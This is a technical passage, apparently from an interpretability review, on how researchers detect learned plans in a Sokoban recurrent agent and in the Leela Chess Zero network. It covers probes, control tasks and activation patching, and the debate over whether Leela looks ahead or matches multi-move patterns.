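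In a second test, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The explicit planners' plans improved the predictions, but the activations of the DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignored the blue square because it had no effect on their reward. However, the predictor's input included the square, so a readable map of the route in the DRC's activations should have helped anyway. The activations may not have helped because Chung and colleagues trained all their agents for only 25 million steps, when the thinking-time effect may still have been developing. Bush and colleagues, who trained theirs for 250 million steps, later studied what the activations contain.

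The study also shows that an agent can be predictable without planning. Chung and colleagues ran copies of the DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned simulator of the game. For both agents, the copies predicted the agent's real actions better than the explicit planners' plans predicted the planners' actions. When the researchers made the simulators less accurate, the predictions from copies generally deteriorated more than those from plans.

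Good negative controls are harder to find, because even a network without memory may represent a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a memoryless ResNet with more than twice as many weights as their DRC. It solved 59% of medium levels, compared with the DRC's 77%, and can neither pace nor use thinking steps. Yet a probe could decode its future box moves about as well as the DRC's. The ResNet apparently computes its route afresh for every move.

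An untrained DRC is a better check on the probe. Even before training, its recurrent state has the same layout as the board, and its random filters pass on information about nearby walls and boxes, so whatever a probe can decode from it comes from the board, the architecture or the probe. Checkpoints from early in training cover the stages between untrained and skilled. Bush and colleagues saved their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit from thinking time as its future moves became easier to decode. The link is suggestive, but many other abilities improve over the same period.

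The DRC applies the same filters at every square, so it can process "push right" the same way everywhere without learning it separately for each square. No control agent removes this property. A slot code needs this kind of sharing between its steps, and here the designers built it in between squares. If the DRC's plans turn out to consist of reusable parts on a map, the architecture is partly responsible, and agents with a different architecture might not develop the same kind of code.

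## Probing activations for future moves

Probing is usually the first step in looking for a plan, because it needs only recordings of the agent and a simple classifier. The researcher chooses a property of the agent's future behaviour, labels it from completed episodes, picks the activations to decode it from, limits what the probe can compute, and sets a baseline to compare it with. Each choice affects what a high score means. Bush and colleagues' study of DRC(3,3), the recurrent Sokoban network, illustrates these steps.

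### From finished episodes to decoded moves

In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan with information about individual squares. They defined two properties of a square. *Agent Approach Direction* records the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box Push Direction* records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The classes for each are up, down, left, right and never, where "never" means the event won't happen in the rest of the episode. Together the two properties describe a map code, which assigns each planned move to a square rather than a time slot.

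The labels come from finished episodes and change as the agent moves. A square that the agent will cross only once is labeled with a direction until the agent steps onto it, and "never" from then on. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes played by the trained agent (about 106,600 moves) and tested them on 1,000 episodes (about 25,700 moves) from a separate set of levels.

For the activations, they used the cell state, which is the network's memory, after the last of the three ticks before each move. They trained separate probes for the three layers. To classify a square, the smallest probe receives only the 32 numbers at that square's position in one layer. If **g** is the list of these numbers, the probe computes a score for each class k,

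l_k = **w**_k · **g**,

and picks the class with the highest score. It has 5 × 32 = 160 adjustable weights and uses the same ones for every square. A second probe also receives the numbers for the eight surrounding squares, which takes 1,440 weights. Neither could trace a route across the board or memorise the answers to thousands of levels.

As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the observation itself, which gives only the type of each square, such as wall or box. They scored all the probes by macro F1 instead of accuracy because most squares belong to the class "never". Judging by the baseline's results, the share is roughly 80% for the agent's moves and 90% for box pushes, so a probe that always answered "never" would be about 90% accurate on box pushes. The F1 score for a class is

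F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the probe's answers for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes, with each class counting equally. Always answering "never" would score only about 0.19.

Averaging the class scores that Bush and colleagues report gives these results:

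| Input to the probe | Agent Approach Direction | Box Push Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Cell state, one square (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 |
| Observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Cell state, 3 × 3 squares (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its only input is which of seven types the square is, and it gives a fixed answer for each type. It never predicts up, down or left, and its predictions of "right" are correct 27% of the time. The 3 × 3 baseline is harder to beat because nearby walls rule out some directions, but its scores are still far below those of the smallest probe on the cell state. A linear probe on the observation cannot compute a route, however many squares it covers, so beating this kind of baseline shows that the network has processed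 the board in some relevant way, though not necessarily by planning.

Adding the eight neighbours raises the baseline score by about 0.25 but raises the cell-state scores by only 0.01 to 0.08. In all three layers, the network therefore seems to keep most of its information about a square's future at that square's own position.

Bush and colleagues also probed for whether the agent would cross a square or push a box off it, regardless of direction. The scores rose only slightly, so the network represents directions as well as the squares along the route. The direction in which the agent leaves a square was moderately harder to decode than the direction from which it arrives. This fits the game, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it, and the two most decodable properties both describe that event.

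They also tested whether the agent stores its plan in time slots, one for each future step. A larger probe, with 10,240 weights, received a whole layer of the cell state and predicted the agent's action exactly one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on up to ten. It did only slightly better than the same probe applied to the observation. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not plan by listing the actions it will take at each step. A map code would produce this result. However, the probe could find only slots that a weighted sum can read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn against treating low probe accuracy as proof that a network does not encode something.

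### How the decoded plan develops

Running the smallest probe on all 64 squares produces a map of arrows across the board. The arrows mostly form connected paths that lead boxes to targets, and they often show a complete solution early in an episode. Some arrows are wrong, more often in the agent's own path than in the box routes, but most of these mistakes are minor and almost all disappear as the agent makes more moves. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent works out the box routes first and then fills in its own movements.

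Bush and colleagues repeated the decoding after each tick or move on hand-designed levels. In some levels, a route starts at a box and grows towards a target. In others, it starts at a target and grows backwards until it reaches a box or joins a partial route coming the other way. Several routes can grow within a single tick. They compare this to bidirectional search, which is efficient because the two ends of a route can meet in the middle. A map suits this process because it can store the end of a route before the middle exists. In a code with time slots, the network would first have to compute how many steps come before the end.

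The decoded routes also change in ways that suggest evaluation, the second condition in Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor where it would trap the agent on the wrong side, then switch to a longer route. In another, two boxes have routes to the same target until one route switches to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, a new route appeared in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five.

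These are a few hand-picked examples, and a simpler process might explain many of them. The network might follow a local rule that erases any arrow leading into a wall or an occupied target and extends the rest. Such a rule would replace blocked routes but could keep an old route when a better one opened, because nothing would block the old route. It would be harder to explain the corridor example this way, because no wall blocks the box there, but the agent cannot get behind it.

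In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over these ticks in all three layers. Because the labels record what the agent eventually did, the rise shows that the decoded plan came to match the agent's behaviour more closely, but it doesn't show that the plan improved.

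A set of corridor levels connects the two. Each level has a box next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the first box onto the nearby target, permanently blocks the corridor. With corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. In examples with the longest corridor, the decoded plan at first included the blocking push. During the thinking steps, the planned path extended backward from the far end, and once it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way. Each extra thinking step let the agent handle a corridor about four squares longer, although the network's filters could have carried information up to nine squares per step.

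During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking time as its future moves became easier to decode, but many other skills improved then too. Bush and colleagues also found that the checkpoints that benefited from thinking time were those whose decoded plans improved between the first and fifteenth tick. This is a closer link because both measurements concern what the network does with the same extra ticks. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, since an agent that behaves differently needs different labels. However, by their description, they measured the benefit by counting the levels that the agent solved only with thinking time. That count would be above zero even if waiting merely changed which levels the agent happened to solve.

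### What a high score can hide

A probe with enough capacity can compute a property that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has one of 45 tags chosen at random. If "dog" gets the tag for verbs, it counts as a verb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these random tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

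A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have reached much of its real-task score by memorisation. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

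A control task for Sokoban could treat the arrangement of walls, boxes and targets around a square as the counterpart of a word. It would give each arrangement a random direction and keep that direction the same on every board. Bush and colleagues relied on small probes and the observation baseline instead. Memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the score of a probe with 160 weights, but a control task would be useful for larger probes.

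The control has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states from the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For Sokoban, a researcher could likewise shuffle the real directions among squares with identical surroundings. A probe that did better on the real labels would have to be using something other than the local layout.

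A control score reflects the representation as well as the probe, because random labels attached to words are easy to recover from any representation that makes the words easy to identify. A high score therefore does not always indicate a flaw in the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an unusual kind of probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective.

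Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe learns as well as how well it ends up doing. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for n examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With K classes and no probe, this takes n log₂ K bits. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a small first block of labels this way. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything she has sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

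L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that predicts well from few examples makes the message short. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones, which are not far apart. But the message for the random tags was more than five times as long, at 515 kilobits compared with 96.

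This measure could be informative about plan codes. In the example with 64 plans, a probe for the first move can learn the slot code from ten plans, while in the holistic code the first move of every new plan takes the full two bits to encode.

Researchers can also compare probes of different sizes to check whether a probe is working out the route itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that larger probes should do better if so, and reports that a two-layer probe beat a four-layer one. This is some evidence that the probe was not working out the route, although larger probes can also do worse because they are harder to train.

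None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe decodes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it remained nearly the same for both networks and above the 50% expected by chance. In an artificial task, they added the letter "c" to random strings, where it was irrelevant to the right answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance.

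Future moves are more relevant to a Sokoban agent than a random letter, but the network might use them for something other than choosing actions. The DRC also estimates its future reward, and knowing which boxes will reach targets helps with that. In principle, the network could use a decodable plan for this estimate while choosing its moves by simpler rules. Only an intervention can show whether the plan affects the moves, and Bush and colleagues later steered the agent by adding the probe's vectors to its cell state.

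Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues review, instead removes what the probe found. If **w** is the direction that a probe uses for a yes-or-no property, the researcher replaces the activations **h** with

**h** − (**h** · **w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**,

and checks whether the behaviour changes. If it does not, the network may have another copy of the information. This is a real possibility in the DRC, where all three layers contain the plan and every layer receives the board again at each tick.

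The probe may also decode a different property that correlates with the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to find grammatical categories but mostly relies on word identity, since many words nearly always belong to one category. The paper suggests predicting the activations from several properties at once instead. If the prediction gets worse when a property is removed, that property explains variation in the activations that the others do not.

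For Sokoban, the list of properties could include the local layout, the shortest route found by a conventional solver, and the moves the agent made. If the agent's moves added nothing once the solver's route was included, the probe might be picking up the geometry of the board rather than the agent's plan. Levels where the agent makes mistakes or chooses between equally short routes would be the most useful, because its moves can differ from the solver's route. Shen and colleagues note that their method is still observational and cannot show what causes the network's behaviour.

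In November 2026, Barez and colleagues agreed with Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 advice to use probes for generating hypotheses. They accept probes as evidence that information is present, but not as evidence of how a network works. Showing that information is present is enough for some purposes, such as detecting a hidden behaviour. Their standards for probing studies include simple probes, results for every layer, checks across random seeds, causal tests and control tasks. Bush and colleagues' study meets all of these except control tasks, for which the observation baseline partly substitutes.

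### When the board already determines the moves

Plans pose a further problem, because an agent's future moves depend so heavily on its current situation. After training, Bush and colleagues' agent always takes the action it rates highest, and nothing in Sokoban's rules is random, so the board and the network's recurrent state determine every later move. Someone with a complete record of both and enough computing power could work out the agent's whole future. Finding information about future moves in the activations is therefore not very informative, and the amount of computation left for the probe matters more. A weighted sum of 32 numbers can compute very little, so a high score means that the network has already done most of the computation by that tick.

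Some future moves are easy to predict. If a box is in a narrow corridor, the agent can push it in only two directions. The next move is also easier to predict than one thirty moves away, but macro F1 combines them in one score. When Du and Chung turned these findings into claims that automated researchers could rediscover, they required the representation to predict several future steps, not just the next action. Reporting the score separately for each distance into the future, and for squares where several directions are possible, would show how much of it reflects foresight.

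### Leaving combinations out

The arrows on the decoded map look like separate parts of a plan partly because the probe makes one prediction per square. Its output would consist of separate arrows even if the network stored routes in larger pieces.

Bush and colleagues' results rule out the most extreme alternative, in which the network has an unrelated pattern for every plan for the whole board. A probe with 160 weights could not have worked on new levels if that were so. But intermediate codes are possible. Suppose that each square has 16 units, one for each pair of consecutive pushes, such as "right, then up" or "right, then right". This code has no unit for "right" alone, but a linear probe could still detect "right" by adding up the four units whose pairs start with it. The probe would score 100%, including on new levels, because all 16 pairs are common enough to occur in training.

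A researcher could tell the two apart by training the probe without any square where a push to the right leads to a push up, then testing it on those squares. In the code made of pairs, the unit for "right, then up" would never have been active during training, so the probe could not have learned to link it to "right". If "right" has its own representation, the probe should do about as well as before. Repeating the test for each common pair would show whether some turns have their own patterns while others do not. Bernardi and colleagues used the same kind of test on monkeys' neurons.

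Other splits would test other kinds of reuse. Training on pushes at most ten moves away and testing on later ones would show whether the network represents near and distant steps in the same way. Training on one half of the board and testing on the other would reveal less about the DRC, which applies the same filters everywhere, than about agents that don't. With several boxes, the researcher could leave out some combinations of routes, so that the training data includes each route but never the two together. If the probe then failed on those combinations, the pattern for one box's route would depend on the agent's plan for another box.

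The split itself can cause the probe to fail. A box often turns upwards because a wall is to its right, so leaving out these turns removes many of the training examples in which a push to the right ends at a wall. The probe may then learn to predict some other direction when there is a wall ahead, the shortcut bias that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe. Researchers can reduce this risk by balancing the wall layouts among the remaining examples. They should also use the same split to train probes on the observation and on an untrained DRC. If those probes lose as much accuracy, the loss reflects the choice of examples more than the agent's plan.

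## Patching activations to find which future moves affect the choice in chess

The most thorough use of activation patching to study future moves is in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. On its own, a slightly smaller version of the network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network learned by imitating the results of searches guided by an earlier version, so its training favoured moves that a search would choose but gave it no search procedure of its own.

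Leela has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The final score of a move depends only on the numbers for the square where the piece starts (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores future moves in the numbers for the squares they involve, which would be a map code like the one the probes suggested in the Sokoban network.

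### Patching one square at a time

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can capture it. Black has to capture, because White's queen stops the king on h8 from escaping to g8. The capture opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the first and second moves both land on g6 and the third lands on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about h4.

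Testing this requires a second board that is almost identical but on which the knight move no longer works. Here the difference is on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run Leela on the original board and record the probability *p* of the winning move.
2. Run it on the altered board and store the activations.
3. Run it on the original board again, but after one layer, say the tenth, overwrite the 768 numbers at one square with those from the altered board.
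4. Let the remaining layers run normally and record the new probability of the winning move.

Patching every square at every layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 patches per puzzle. Jenner and colleagues measured each patch's effect as the reduction in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A reduction of 1 divides the odds by about 2.7 whatever the starting probability, so effects can be compared between puzzles.

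The choice of altered board determines what a patch can reveal. If a new pawn attacked g6 directly, almost any method of choosing moves would react to it, so the patch would provide little evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for changes that affect Leela but barely affect a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred small changes by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by at most 0.2. They discarded changes that clearly improved the player's position, since these often just create a better move, such as capturing an exposed queen. From the rest, they took the change that altered the weak network's output least.

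Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to select the puzzles. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that had a single winning move, and removed those in which the weak network gave any of the player's moves in the solution more than a 10% chance. Leela had to give each of these moves at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, because otherwise there would be no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained, so the results apply to a small and deliberately difficult selection. Anecdotally, Jenner found the same mechanisms much less often in random positions.

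### The square of the third move

After layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that one, the first move's target and the altered square. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because it uses whichever of the 61 squares matters most in each puzzle.

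The important square also changes with depth. In early layers it must be the altered square, because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers it is the first move's target, which Leela uses to compute the move's score. Only the importance of the third move's target in the middle layers needs an explanation such as look-ahead.

Patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even when that reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that the first move remains good even if Leela fails to represent the best reply. They also do not know why source squares matter so little.

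In a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions, so information on h4 can affect a decision about g6 only if heads carry it there. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that set how much information each square takes from each square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest entry was the one that brings information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this one entry to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

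This result depends heavily on sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the first move's target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. When the reply lands on a different square, most of the effects are weaker but follow the same pattern. The exception is L12H12, where zeroing the other entries does more damage in these positions than zeroing the entry between the two targets. The head may function differently there.

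By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues also found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, whose attention follows the way those pieces move. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out the consequences of future moves as well as current ones. In the example, a rook head could carry the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king. To test this, they blocked the flow of information out of the third move's target square in the heads for the type of piece making that move. They left open the connection to the piece's source square so that Leela could still represent the move. In 60% of puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

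Finally, they trained a probe modelled on L12H12. If **h**_y is the residual stream at square y and **h**₁ is the residual stream at the first move's target, the probe scores y as the third move's target by

score(y) = (U**h**_y) · (V**h**₁),

plus a learned constant. U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. A second probe of the same form then predicts the source square.

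The random copy shows that the probe's own weights don't account for all of its accuracy, but it is a fairly easy control to beat. U and V together have 49,152 weights, about 300 times as many as the smallest Sokoban probe. A network trained to describe the current board in detail, without looking ahead, would be a harder comparison. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the interventions are less obviously about future moves than the probe is, and that their effects are large where they occur but absent in some puzzles.

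### Fifth moves, seventh moves and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer solutions and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each puzzle's label has one digit per move, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because its first two moves land on the same square and its third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

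Leela handles these types of puzzle differently. L12H12 is the most important head in type 112 puzzles, but two heads in layer 11 matter more in type 111 puzzles, where all three moves land on one square. In types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active when it does not.

The fifth move's target affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on the preceding moves. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the fifth move lands elsewhere. It was moderate in 11234 puzzles and weak in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece that made the fourth. The third move followed the same pattern, with the largest effect in 112 puzzles, then 123, then 122. Attention head L12H12 also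 roughly followed this pattern, and in 11223 puzzles it carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's target.

If the same mechanism handles the third and fifth moves, Leela does not have to learn each step of a line separately. A slot code lacks this reuse across positions unless its slots share weights. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a pattern of captures rather than to a particular point in time. The evidence is fairly good but incomplete. Two types of five-move puzzle, 12334 and 12344, do not fit the pattern, and the ordering is only partly visible for seventh moves. A seventh move's target has a small effect on the choice, and a probe for it does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit.

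Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's second and fourth moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. The network might not use this information, or the information might reach the output by several routes.

All of these puzzles have one clearly best line. To test whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The continuations also had to be clear, and the first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, and L12H12 seemed to carry information within each line separately.

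Leela therefore probably represents follow-ups to both candidate moves, but it may not compare them in any elaborate way. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. A network that scored each move separately would produce Cruz's result even without comparing the two lines before the output.

Jenner described a more telling experiment to Filan. In a few positions with two ways to start a winning sequence, disrupting either one alone left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, while disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. This would be expected if the estimate depended on whether at least one of the two ways wins. Jenner's team did not test this systematically because suitable puzzles were hard to find automatically.

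### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

The main objection to these findings, made in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), is that Leela has learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It may have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as that the move fails if a black knight guards h4 or a bishop can drop back to h6.

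Such a pattern depends on h4, so patching h4 would damage it. Cutting the connection between h4 and g6 would too, because information about h4 would have to reach g6. A probe could find the third move because the pattern includes it. p.b. argues that experiments of this kind cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching even in principle, because any network that solves these puzzles must have the relevant information somewhere. Cruz likewise concedes that either could explain the results.

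To test whether Leela chooses the right first move because it has found a forced mate, p.b. used its second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. If Leela has found the mate, it should also predict a win. The test used problems by chess composers, which look unlike ordinary games and have solutions that are usually hard to guess. After removing problems with invented rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, p.b. had 1,895 left.

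Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its average estimate of the chance of winning was about 40% in those it solved and 30% in those it did not. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas a player who calculates finds longer ones harder. Even when it chose the right move, its estimate fell to around zero if the side to move was far enough behind in material. p.b. concluded that calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but accepted that pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead would also fit the results.

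Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that Leela probably gets many first moves right because they look natural, without working out why they work. The original study had excluded such cases by dropping puzzles that the weak network could solve. Jenner predicted that on the composed problems the patching effects would be smaller, the weak network would often assign the right move a reasonable probability, and Leela would get many of the later moves wrong. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's overall strength, but objected to using such unusual problems to rule out a larger contribution.

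The reply seems right about what the test can show. A low estimate on a composed problem suggests that Leela did not find the mate, but it is little evidence about puzzles in which Leela did. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions using the estimated chance of winning as the measure and got similar results, so both outputs depend on the third move's square in their puzzles. The test is better evidence against a general search procedure, which should have found at least the short mates.

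The two sides disagree more about how far Leela can combine reusable parts than about whether it has them. p.b. accepts that Leela has general circuits for questions such as whether a bishop can reach a given square. If no training game had included a bishop dropping back to block this kind of rook mate, a pattern recogniser would still play the knight sacrifice, because nothing would have linked the bishop's move to that pattern. A network that looks ahead would represent the position after the rook move, apply its ordinary knowledge of bishops, and reject the sacrifice.

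Jenner sees a continuum in how broadly a network might generalise. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's checkmate on one square might recognise the same defence on the next square, on other files, against any rook mate, or against mates by other pieces. Each step requires a more general mechanism, and Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle. The piece-movement heads are evidence of some generality, since they handle the consequences of future moves in many positions.

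p.b. proposed an experiment that would put numbers on the disagreement. A network would learn to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but one tactical theme would be missing from its lessons in predicting mates. If it looks ahead, it could combine the moves it has learned with its ability to recognise a final position, and so predict mates of the missing kind. p.b. expects it to fail almost completely. Jenner expects it to succeed for a narrow theme and is unsure about broad ones, such as all mates on the back rank.

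The closest result concerns a different network and leaves the question open. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on data that excluded every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network completely solved 54.7% of puzzles with such sets of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. This shows that it does not need to have seen the exact set of pieces in training. But a third queen often leaves the tactic unchanged, so a network that recognises multi-move patterns could do about as well. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where few familiar patterns apply, 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched the top choice of the chess engine Stockfish.

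### Winning moves that do not reach the output

The evidence for look-ahead so far comes from puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles it gets wrong. They adapted the logit lens, which feeds the activations from an intermediate layer into the network's final stage to see which move it would choose at that point. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice after some intermediate layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues.

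A winning move could rank first in one of 15 layers by chance, so they repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching activations at the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a larger effect than zeroing all the other entries in 61.6% of them. A probe decoded the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, but probes on random networks were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles.

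In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead. The logit lens shows that later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this tendency, which is sensible in most games, keeps Leela from playing the winning move.

They tested the idea by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations. They used ordinary positions to find the direction in the residual stream that makes Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then added a vector in the opposite direction after layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and introduced 129 new ones. Random vectors were far less effective.

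This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering only brings out solutions Leela has already computed, because steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had produced the answer. Puzzle solutions are often attacking moves, so a general push towards attack will sometimes produce one by itself.

The training objective does not explain the override. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught Leela to play that move.

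A newer Leela network shows a similar pattern of near misses. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found that the right move was its second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Further training through self-play without search raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. The gains came from puzzles in which the right move had already been a close alternative, and the training did not help the network find any solution to which it had originally given less than about a 5% chance. They conjecture that the training corrected the same override, but they did not look inside the network to check. Training on puzzles alone produced the largest tactical gains but lowered playing strength by about 260 points, so steering that solves more puzzles may not make Leela a better player.

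The forgotten puzzles complicate predicting an agent's actions from its plans. Information about a future move can causally raise the probability of the right first move, which is the usual test of whether the network uses that information, and still be outweighed by another influence two layers later. Patching measures how much the information contributes, but even a large contribution does not guarantee that the agent will follow the plan.

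### Features that can move between squares

Patching a whole square replaces 768 numbers at once, whatever they represent. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked at a finer scale on a newer Leela network, BT4. They trained replacement components that approximate each layer using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any square. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a square this bishop can reach". They weakened features one at a time to trace which ones affect each candidate move.

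Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 and give checkmate, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. Black has a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 blocks it from protecting the pawn. One feature in the network is active on squares that an enemy rook covers along its row, including g7 but not h7. When they copied this feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the queen move dropped to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated the pawn as protected by the rook.

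In this experiment, a single part of the representation keeps its meaning when it is moved to another square. In Smolensky's terms, "covered by an enemy rook" is a filler and the square is its role. This is the clearest sign of a compositional code in Leela, but it concerns the current board. The experiment did not move a planned action from one line of play to another.

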